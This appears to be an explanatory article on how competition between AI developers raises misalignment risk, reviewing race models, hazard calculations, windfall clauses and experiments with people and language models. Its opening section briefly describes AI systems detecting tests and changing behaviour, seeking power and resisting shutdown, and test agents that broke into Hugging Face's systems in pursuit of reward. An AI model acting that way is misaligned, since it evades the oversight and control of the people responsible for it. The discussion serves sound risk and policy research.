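# How much competitive racing raises the probability of AI misalignment catastrophe

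## What does it mean to say that racing raises the risk?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, often very capably. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two sources of misalignment. Developers can specify an objective badly, so that the system follows it as written but not as they meant it. Training also rewards behaviour without revealing the goal behind it. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, and the differences may appear only once the system is in use. Testing helps less than one would hope, because the most advanced systems can often tell a test from real use and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly.

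A misalignment catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control to AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It requires no malice on the system's part. Power, resources and a better chance of survival help with almost any goal, so a very capable system would have reason to gather them and to resist shutdown. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, name the feared results as AI takeover, permanent human disempowerment and perhaps extinction. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.)

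The word "irreversible" excludes many cases of misalignment. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite the episode as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. OpenAI moved to contain the agents, so this was misalignment but not a catastrophe. The definition also excludes war between states and a dictator's use of an AI system that obeys him perfectly, although a race could make both more likely.

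Racing means that each company or country chooses its own speed and level of care, and gains by arriving before its rivals. Under coordinated development, the same limits on speed or risk bind all the rivals. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model racing firms but think their results might also hold for competition between the United States and China.

In late 2026 the front runners are a handful of American companies. A ranking of public models in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts Anthropic first, with OpenAI, Google and Meta also ahead of the best Chinese model. The Chinese developers include Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. According to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, they have been only about six months behind the Americans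 for some time. Whether the Chinese state is racing towards AGI is disputed. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign of it, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress.

Not every agreement between rivals counts as coordinated development. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, but they are still racing. The economist Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord is voluntary, asks for safety controls and audits, and sets no limit on how fast anyone develops.

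### The racing penalty

The racing penalty is a difference between two probabilities:

racing penalty = (probability of misalignment catastrophe under racing) − (probability of misalignment catastrophe under coordinated development)

The racing penalty is the probability of misalignment catastrophe under racing minus the probability under coordination, measured in percentage points. If the probability is 30 percent under racing and 20 percent under coordination, the penalty is 10 points. Its size matters because governments have to weigh it against the argument that restraint hands the lead to China.

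The two probabilities must be measured up to the same milestone in AI development, not the same calendar date. If they covered only the years before 2030, a slow developer would look safe simply because it had not yet built the dangerous systems. Gan avoids this by measuring the risk over the whole takeoff period in both cases, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. In Gan's model, that period lasts 18 months under racing and 69 months under coordination.

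A harder choice is what to compare racing with. Gan's model has three companies, all in one country and with no foreign rivals. Its racing case carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, and Gan computes several alternatives to it:

| What happens instead of racing | Probability of catastrophe | Points below racing |
|---|---|---|
| One limit on research binds all three companies | about 6% | 69 |
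| One limit binds all three, but may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 47% | 28 |
| One company slows down alone and the other two respond as they like | 57% | 18 |

So in the same model, the race is 69 points riskier than one alternative and 18 points riskier than another. Two people who say that racing adds 18 points and 69 points could have the same views about AI and be comparing the race with different alternatives. Strictly, only the two rows with a common limit yield a racing penalty. The 18 points are how much one company reduces the risk by slowing down alone, while nothing limits the others.

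The model contains no foreign companies, so a limit on its three companies is a limit on everyone. In the real world, the 69 points would therefore correspond to a worldwide rule that binds Chinese developers as well as American ones. A rule that binds only American developers is a different case, and would be weaker if Chinese developers kept racing.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the source of Gan's 75 percent, contains a worked example of the American rule, in which outside assessors would estimate the risk that each company runs and the government would cap it. The forecasters suppose that this could lower the probability from 75 to around 40 percent, a gap of 35 points, while the United States stayed ahead of China. They say they are highly uncertain and offer the numbers as an illustration, and Gan uses them the same way. Any other estimate of the racing penalty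 also depends on assumptions about who would slow down, by how much, and for how long.

### Points and ratios

Two racing penalties of equal size can correspond to very different relative increases in risk. If racing raises the probability of catastrophe from 2 to 6 percent, the penalty is 4 points and the risk triples. If racing raises it from 40 to 44 percent, the penalty is also 4 points, but the risk is only 1.1 times what it was.

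Percentage points are the right measure for deciding how much to sacrifice to prevent racing. In both cases racing causes about four extra catastrophes in every hundred futures, and preventing them is worth the same sacrifice whatever the starting risk. The ratio shows how much of the danger is due to racing. Coordination would remove two thirds of the risk in the low case but only one eleventh in the high case, where most of the risk has other causes and a treaty on speed would still leave a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. A ratio needs to be reported with its starting level, because racing can triple a risk that still stays below 10 percent.

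### Hazard

Most models of racing use a monthly rate, because racing changes both how dangerous each month is and how many months the danger lasts. This rate, called the hazard, is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given month if it has not happened already. Aircraft regulators use a similar rate. The AI Futures Project cites the American limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for a catastrophic failure condition, and suggests that an AI company might run an existential risk of up to 1 percent per month.

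Adding up the monthly hazards gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − exp(−H), where exp is the exponential function. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. The probability is below 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only to the futures that have survived until then. This difference is small here but large at higher hazards. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, and a policy that halved that hazard would still leave a probability of 50 percent. The two four-point rises also take different amounts of extra hazard, about 0.04 to go from 2 to 6 percent and about 0.07 to go from 40 to 44 percent.

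Hazard comes from two sources, and a change of speed affects them differently. State hazard builds up each month that a model of a given capability exists, because the model is in use, has access to computers, and could escape control. Step hazard comes from each advance to a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on the number of advances, not directly on how long they take.

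A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose ten steps separate today's models from the end of the takeoff period, each with a step hazard of 2 percent, and the state hazard is 1 percent a month throughout. Developers who take one step a month accumulate a hazard of 0.20 from the steps and 0.10 from the months, which gives a 26 percent probability of catastrophe. Developers who take two months per step accumulate 0.20 from the steps and 0.20 from the months, so slowing down raises the probability to 33 percent. But if safety researchers use the extra time well enough to halve every hazard, the slower developers' total falls to 0.20 and their probability of catastrophe to 18 percent.

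The argument that racing is dangerous therefore depends heavily on what people learn in the months that slower development adds. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats safety knowledge as a stock that lowers every later hazard, so the earlier it is gained, the more hazards it lowers. If safety research taught nothing in Gan's model, slower development would only prolong the exposure to risk. Racing companies would not slow down, and a common rule would not require them to.

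### Three routes from racing to risk

Racing could raise the probability of catastrophe by leaving less time for safety research, by reducing the effort and testing that developers put into safety each month, and by keeping rivals from sharing what they learn about safety.

Of the ways racing can raise risk, formal models best capture the loss of time. Gan's comparisons hold every company's spending on safety at 5 percent of its computing power, so the 69 points come entirely from speed. It is less certain how much each month of delay helps. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a view that favours racing because progress in alignment depends on having more capable AI systems to study. If that is right, months gained before such systems exist help little. The AI Futures Project's forecasters favour slowing down, but their position is compatible with this view. They want most of the slowdown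 late in the takeoff period, when going too fast is most dangerous and the AI systems of the day can help with the research.

How much time a front runner can take without losing first place depends on its lead, the number of months by which it is ahead of its closest rival. Anthropic's closest rival is another American company, while the US government's is China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, but thirteen to fourteen if Chinese companies could not follow closely behind American ones, for instance by training their models on the outputs of American models. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) quotes the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the front runner halted. These figures are consistent because a follower that learns from the leader slows down when the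 leader stops producing anything to learn from, so catching up during a pause would take longer than the lead in months.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks the lead over China limits how much democracies can slow down. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make slowing acceptable, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. This is a practical problem for anyone who proposes using the lead to make time for safety, because the slowdown will never happen if no lead is considered large enough.

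Effort is separate from time, since a developer could spend two years on a model and still test it badly. The safety tax is the speed or performance that a developer gives up to be careful. Safety research and the training of stronger models compete for the same chips. Some safe designs also cost more to run. The AI Futures Project's examples include systems whose reasoning stays readable to humans, constant monitoring of the AI agents a company uses internally, and algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. A company that accepts the safety tax gives up part of its lead unless its rivals accept the same tax.

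Competition reduces safety effort even if no company wants that. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, describes how one company cuts its safety investment, the others feel pressure to match the cut, and all end up investing less than they would prefer while their relative positions stay about the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the reasoning behind racing with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced.

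Racing also discourages companies from sharing safety findings. A company with plenty of time and money for safety may still lack a result it needs because a rival has kept it secret. Rendall and colleagues expect a race between the United States and China to make co-operation on essential safety research much harder and to encourage secrecy, which would also leave the public less able to debate the risks. They favour joint research because nobody knows who will deploy the first superintelligent system, and whoever does will need to know how to align it.

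However, there are some safety arguments for secrecy. Published methods help rivals catch up, and a smaller lead leaves the front runner less room for caution. Compulsory openness can also defeat its own purpose. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies publish the code and results of a required share of their safety research, but concedes that a strict rule might lead companies to keep their best models and algorithms out of the experiments. The published work would then apply less well to the systems that matter most.

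## What does the "racing to the precipice" model predict?

Much of the theory of AI races builds on a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper asks how careful rival teams would be if the first to build powerful AI gained far more than latecomers could expect. The model doesn't include time, so it covers how racing affects safety effort but not how it affects the time available for safety research.

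### The rules of the race

The model has n teams, each with a capability c representing its talent, money and other resources. Capabilities are random and independent, and every value between 0 and a maximum µ is equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

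The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point. If µ is 10, capabilities usually differ by several points, so a team seldom overtakes another by dropping its precautions. If µ is 0.1, the weakest team can beat the strongest by taking more risk.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, at e = 0.4 a rival's safe victory is 40 percent as bad as a disaster, and at e = 1 it is just as bad. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer disaster to a rival's success.

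Under these payoffs, a team is more likely to win if it cuts safety, but winning with no safety at all is worthless because it ends in disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Teams could reach it gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others' cuts.

### When every team knows every capability

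The simplest case is full information. Suppose the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ, and the leader chooses a safety level s.

1. If the runner-up accepts defeat, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the runner-up.
2. To win instead, the runner-up has to make up the gap by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. Its victory is then worth about s − Δ.
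3. Undercutting pays if s − Δ is more than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e. If it takes more care, the runner-up overtakes it, and if it takes less, it adds danger without improving its position. Once the gap Δ is as large as e, the leader can choose complete safety without being overtaken.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9, the runner-up has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the runner-up would get a payoff of 0.4 by accepting defeat and almost 0.5 by undercutting the leader on safety, so it would undercut. At a safety level of 0.6, both options are worth 0.3, so the runner-up has no reason to undercut. The leader therefore chooses 0.6, and the probability of disaster is 40 percent. If enmity were 1, the leader would have to lower its safety level to 0.3, and the probability would be 70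 percent.

The runner-up also cuts its safety, although it loses. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recovers the same equilibrium as a limiting case of a more general model. In that equilibrium, the runner-up's safety is (1 − e)Δ/e, which is 0.3 in the example. This gives it a score of 0.3, equal to the leader's. A tie counts as a win for the leader, but the leader would lose if it added any safety.

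To get the risk before anyone knows the capabilities, one averages over all possible gaps. The n capabilities cut the range from 0 to µ into n + 1 pieces, which are equally long on average, and the gap between the top two teams is one of these pieces. Its average length is µ/(n + 1). As long as µ is no larger than e, the leader's average safety is that length divided by e, so

probability of disaster = 1 − µ/(e(n + 1))

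With µ = e = 1 this becomes n/(n + 1), or 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five.

When µ is larger than e, some gaps allow complete safety, and any excess beyond that buys nothing. The formula in *Racing to the Precipice* then has an extra term:

probability of disaster = 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ)

For two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1, the three terms sum to 1 − 2/3 + 1/12 = 5/12, or about 42 percent. A gap of size Δ has probability density (2 − Δ)/2 and leads to disaster with probability 1 − Δ if Δ is below 1. The remaining quarter of gaps are 1 or more and carry no risk. Integrating (1 − Δ)(2 − Δ)/2 from 0 to 1 also gives 5/12.

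### When teams know less

If each team knows only its own capability, it must judge from that how likely it is to be ahead. In equilibrium, with n teams and enmity e, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(e(n − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and an enmity of 1, that is half its capability. Weaker teams therefore take more risk, but the strongest team still wins, so a race is dangerous only when even the strongest team is weak.

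If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth es more to it than losing, so it gains esε/µ. But the victories it would have had anyway, with probability 1/n, are now less safe, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal at s = µ/(en), again up to a maximum of 1.

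Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to the case in which teams don't know their own capability. They knew what resources they had but had little idea how hard the problem was or which route would lead to a solution. In 2026 outsiders rank the leading companies' public models against one another, so the situation is much nearer to full information, although the companies' unreleased models may be stronger.

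The formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | µ | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

### What raises and lowers the risk

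When skill counts for more (a higher µ), the risk falls under all three information conditions, because cutting corners gains a team less. When µ is close to 0, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines µ, and that the best available option is to steer research towards approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage.

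Lower enmity also reduces the risk in every case. With full information, the leader's safety depends on the gap divided by the enmity, so halving the enmity reduces the risk exactly as much as doubling µ, which is why 42 percent appears twice in the last column of the table. Enmity is easier to change than µ. To lower it, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between groups, sharing discoveries and merging into joint projects.

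More teams usually mean more danger. The gap between the top two teams tends to be smaller with five teams than with two, so the leader has less room to take precautions. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In the last two rows of the table, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1 percent, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. Armstrong and colleagues give this exception little weight, because splitting up teams would help only in unusual conditions and the separated teams would have to forget how capable the others were.

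Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, some of it moves from safety to speed, which raises the risk of doom if a firm does reach AGI. This suggests that the harmful effect of extra competitors doesn't come only from the assumptions of the 2013 model.

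The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The risk is lowest, or tied for lowest, when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When enmity is high and µ is fairly large, the risk is higher if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. When µ and enmity are both low, the reverse can hold, as in the fourth row of the table.

Whether openness is dangerous also depends on how much luck affects the race. In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let a weaker state sometimes win by luck, and vary how reliably a small lead brings victory. When states learn each other's strength, those far apart compete less, while those nearly level cut safety drastically. The second effect outweighs the first only when a small lead nearly always decides the race. Otherwise, openness is safer than each state knowing only its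 own strength. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that, in a model with repeated moves, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their result with the Cold War. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that it was narrowly behind. The United States then gave new priority to a satellite programme it had allowed to drift, and launched its own satellite within four months. With intercontinental missiles, by contrast, the Soviet Union boasted about its arsenal without showing it, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The Americans built quickly, and by 1961 they had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. These cases fit the model's account of when states race hard, but they are weaker evidence about safety because they show how fast the states built, not how many precautions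 they dropped.

### Sharing the winnings

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) used the model to test a policy that would lower enmity. Under a windfall clause, AI firms promise to give a large share of any extreme profits to good causes. The losers also value those causes at least somewhat, so the clause narrows the difference between winning and losing.

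Suppose the winner gives away a share τ of the prize. Bova and colleagues describe the firms' attitude to the gift by a donation enmity d, on the same scale as e. At d = 0 a firm values the donated money as highly as its own profits, and at d = 1 it regards the donation as no better than a disaster. The clause multiplies the enmity between firms by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

and the leader's safety becomes the gap divided by this smaller enmity.

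In the earlier example, with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chose a safety level of 0.6. If the firms pledge half of the prize and d is 0.4, the effective enmity falls to about 0.31, the leader's safety rises to 0.96, and the probability of disaster drops from 40 to 4 percent. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.77, even though it gives away half of its winnings, and the runner-up's rises from 0.3 to 0.53. A pledge of about 53 percent would remove the risk.

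Firms have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous, because the clause then removes more risk. In Bova and colleagues' standard case (two firms, µ = 2, e = 0.5), firms that do not yet know their capabilities gain from pledging the whole prize if d is at most about 0.4. With more competitors, firms can gain by signing even if they would rather see a rival win than see the money go to the chosen causes.

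Bova and colleagues also conclude that firms would rarely want to leave the clause after learning one another's capabilities. This looks too optimistic, because a leader whose gap is at least as large as the enmity would be completely safe without the clause, which only costs it money. In the standard case, about 56 percent of races have such a leader. If that leader left, the danger would not increase, but the good causes would lose the money from that firm.

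In the version that Bova and colleagues analyse, the clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed. They concede that a firm with transformative AI might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts that are supposed to make it pay. If rivals doubt that the winner will pay, they will race as though there were no clause.

### Why the model cannot size the racing penalty

In the worked example, a rule requiring complete safety from both teams would raise the leader's payoff from 0.6 to 1 and the runner-up's from 0.3 to 0.5, and the leader would still win. Without the rule, the teams would not both stay at complete safety, because the runner-up could cut its safety to just under 0.7, win, and get almost 0.7 instead of 0.5.

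Under the rule, the probability of disaster is zero, because complete safety eliminates all risk in this model. The racing penalty is therefore 40 points, the entire risk. Every percentage in the table is likewise entirely a racing penalty. The 67 percent for two teams with full information and µ = e = 1 is a penalty of 67 points only because Armstrong and colleagues assume that enough care always prevents disaster and that a total lack of care always leads to it.

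The racing penalty depends on these two assumptions. Suppose instead that AI built with no precautions causes a catastrophe with probability A, and AI built with complete precautions causes one with probability B. With an enmity of 1, the leader's choice does not change. The runner-up gets nothing if it loses and will give up all its safety to win, so the leader sets its safety level equal to the gap, the most it can choose and still win. With two teams and µ = 1, this gap averages one third, so the racing penalty is two thirds of the difference between A and B.

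| Risk with no precautions (A) | Risk with complete precautions (B) | Risk under racing | Racing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 67% | 67 points |
| 90% | 10% | 63% | 53 points |
| 30% | 10% | 23% | 13 points |
| 90% | 80% | 87% | 7 points |

The race is the same in every row, but the penalty ranges from 7 to 67 points because it depends on facts about alignment that the model does not contain. Someone who thinks alignment is easy and someone who thinks it is nearly impossible could both accept the model and expect a small penalty.

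The two-thirds figure is no firmer, because it depends on µ, which Armstrong and colleagues give no way to measure. In their version of the model, with two teams, full information and an enmity of 1, the probability of disaster falls from nearly 100 percent when µ is close to 0 to about 10 percent when µ is 10. The journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), is suitably cautious. It says that the results point towards ways of making AI development safer if the same results hold up in more realistic models. Gan cites the model for the mechanism by which the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives, and treats the size of the effect as a separate problem.

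Even the direction of the model's prediction depends on the assumption that safety precautions slow a company down. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, questions this in *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's discussion of the same race model in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He suggests that customers might reward careful companies, and that systems working closely with people might need to be safe to be useful. To the extent that he is right, a company could take some precautions without slowing down, and competition would not discourage those. The model still applies to precautions that do slow a company down, such as long tests before release or leaving a stronger system unused.

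The model may also understate the danger, because it assumes that only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider races in which the loser's technology can cause a disaster too. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more to the outcome, because each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. Their version seems closer to AI development, where a company in second or third place also trains and runs powerful systems.

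Finally, each team in the model chooses its safety level once. Real companies can watch their rivals and change course in response many times before anyone builds the decisive system. This lets them punish a rival that cuts corners, but it also gives them more chances to cut corners themselves.

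## When do rivals in a repeated race skip safety?

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which rivals repeatedly choose between speed and care and can react to each other's last move. The race has W rounds. In each round, a player makes either a safe move, which costs a little and advances it one step, or an unsafe move, which costs nothing and advances it s steps, where s > 1. The players also split a small income each round in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a large prize, B, and players who finish together share it.

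An unsafe player risks a setback that wipes out all its own earnings but not its rival's. The probability of a setback is pᵣ for a player that was unsafe in every round, half of pᵣ for one unsafe in half the rounds, and zero for one that was always safe.

Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory to simulate a hundred players who race in pairs. Players tend to copy the strategies of those who earned more, with occasional errors, rather than working out their best move. Some always play safe and some always play unsafe. Others are conditionally safe, meaning they start with a safe move and then repeat their rival's last move. The model predicts the mix of strategies that the population settles into over time.

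### Two thresholds and three regions

In a short race, the prize dwarfs the income from single rounds. An unsafe player needs only W/s rounds to finish, so it earns the prize s times as fast. Measured in units of B/W, the prize per round of a safe race, the payoffs are roughly:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe player earns | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe player earns | (1 − pᵣ)s | (1 − pᵣ)s/2 |

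Two safe players earn more than two unsafe players if 1/2 is greater than (1 − pᵣ)s/2, which simplifies to

pᵣ > 1 − 1/s

This is the point at which safety becomes better for the group. Safety needs a higher risk than that to spread by imitation, because safe players lose the whole prize whenever they meet an unsafe one. It spreads more easily than unsafe play only if a safe player earns more on average when half of its rivals are safe and half are unsafe. Adding up each row of the table gives the condition 1/2 > 3(1 − pᵣ)s/2, or

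pᵣ > 1 − 1/(3s)

If skipping safety makes a player 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78, and there are three regions:

| Setback probability (s = 1.5) | What spreads | What is better for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | Safe play | Safe play |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe play | Safe play |
| Below 33% | Unsafe play | Unsafe play |

The dilemma occurs in the middle region. At a setback probability of 60 percent, two safe players earn 0.5 each and two unsafe players earn only 0.3 each. But a player that skips safety against a safe rival earns 0.6, so mutual safety doesn't last. Conditionally safe players don't prevent this in a short race, because they fall behind in the first round, before they have anything to react to, and never catch up.

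Even in the top region, two companies that each maximise their own payoff could both keep skipping safety. At a setback probability of 90 percent, a company whose rival always skips safety earns almost nothing by being careful, but has a one-in-ten chance of keeping half the prize if it skips safety too. In a large population, however, imitation would favour safety.

The bottom region exists only because the model rewards finishing sooner. If the payoff were the total prize instead of the prize per round, two unsafe players would share the same prize as two safe ones but also risk losing it, so safety would be better for the group at any level of risk. The upper threshold would be 67 percent, and the dilemma would cover all risk levels below it.

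### What the regions imply for regulation

Han and colleagues conclude that a safety rule helps only in the middle region. It is unnecessary in the top region, and in the bottom region it delays innovation that the model counts as beneficial. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of the same research programme, describes how penalties for everyone reduce unsafe play in the middle region but over-regulate the bottom one. Penalties that apply only where there is a voluntary safety commitment reduce unsafe play in the middle region without over-regulating the bottom one.

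The type of penalty also matters. In the 2019 model, a player caught skipping safety loses its income for that round. The chance of getting caught doesn't affect either threshold, because a round's income is trivial next to the prize. This holds even if the player also loses its income for many later rounds. So in a short race, a regulator would have to either put the prize at risk or limit speed directly.

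In a long race, the prize is so distant that the income from each round matters more. Conditionally safe players do well there because they lose little by reacting one round late. With the paper's standard values and no chance of getting caught, they can hold off unsafe players once the setback probability exceeds 25 percent. Unsafe play is better for the group up to 50 percent, so Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking between those two figures. Companies that expect decisive AI soon are closer to the short race.

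A regulator would need to know which region it was in, and for advanced AI nobody can measure s or pᵣ with much confidence. "Better for the group" also counts only the racers' own earnings, so a 30 percent chance of disaster would qualify if the racers gained enough from speed, whatever happened to everyone else.

### More rivals and uneven networks

Adding competitors widens the range between the two thresholds where the dilemma occurs. With N players, the lower threshold stays at 1 − 1/s, but the upper one becomes 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. When s = 1.5, the upper threshold rises from 78 percent with two players to 94 percent with five, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe player, who then takes the prize.

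These results assume that every player is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places simulated players on networks where each races only its neighbours. On a grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, almost nothing changed. On "scale-free" networks, where a few hubs have very many links and most players have few, unsafe play became much less common in short races, and the dilemma region shrank but did not disappear.

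Hubs, the players with the most neighbours, take part in more races, so they can earn more in total, and their neighbours copy them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's earnings by its number of neighbours, most of the improvement disappeared. They also made some players always play safe, starting with the best connected. In the dilemma region, doing this to the hubs sharply reduced unsafe play across the whole network, which suggests that regulators could concentrate on a few influential firms.

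This may be useful advice for the wider AI industry, but it is less reassuring about the frontier, where the few companies building the strongest models all compete with one another. Their situation is much closer to the original model than to a network of hubs and outlying players.

### The game with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this game online. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company racing against one other person. A safe move gained 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

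Unsafe moves also earned more points in each round. Two unsafe players earned 2 points each, and two safe players earned 1 each. An unsafe player facing a safe one earned 2.4 to the other's 0.6. At the end, however, the winner could lose everything. The chance of that was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

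Two players who were always safe could expect about 59 points each. Two who were always unsafe could expect slightly more at the lowest risk level (61 points), but far less at the middle (27) and highest (7) levels.

The participants barely responded to the level of maximum risk. From the second round on, they chose the unsafe move 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60, and 56.4 percent when it was 90. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, and the data did not support it. They added the 10 percent group later. Its higher rate of unsafe play was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. Controlling for nationality matters because 69 percent of that group were South African,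 compared with 23 percent of the group whose maximum risk was 60 percent.

The odds that a participant chose the unsafe move more than doubled if the opponent had just done so. Participants' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their moves. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, and they warn against reading the results as cause and effect.

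The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being behind was associated with more unsafe play when both players had just been safe, but this was barely significant in one version of the regression and not significant in another. In the simpler version, which ignores how the factors interact, the estimate has the opposite sign.

The experiment also had no condition without a rival. It shows that people often skip safety in a race, even when the expected loss is large, but not how much less often they would skip it without a rival.

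### The game with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player game and compared their choices with the human data. Each model supplied 60 players, spread over the three risk levels. Over the first five rounds, 56 percent of people's moves were unsafe, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

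Pham and colleagues give rates by risk level for five of the models. The human rates below leave out the first round, so small differences between people and models mean little. The last column shows what an evolutionary model of the experiment predicts when players strongly favour whatever earns more.

| Maximum risk | People | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Evolutionary model |
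|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 57.7% | 12.3% | 83.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% | 70.8% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 56.7% | 14.5% | 62.6% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 1.9% |

Neither the people nor any of these five models made the abrupt switch to safety that the theory predicts. Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, came closest, skipping safety almost every time at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest. Fernández Domingos and Han could fit their evolutionary model to the human data only by assuming that players respond weakly to earnings and often behave at random.

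The models' choices also depended heavily on wording. Among the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way, instructing them to be very bold instead of very cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of competitors in races of three to five players, but this is a weak test of the theory because the payoffs also changed with group size.

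It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules but only 17 percent of those that required calculating an expected payoff. They present all their findings as exploratory. The share of unsafe moves is some evidence of how a model responds to a particular prompt, but very little evidence of how a company would behave.

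### A setback that strikes only one player

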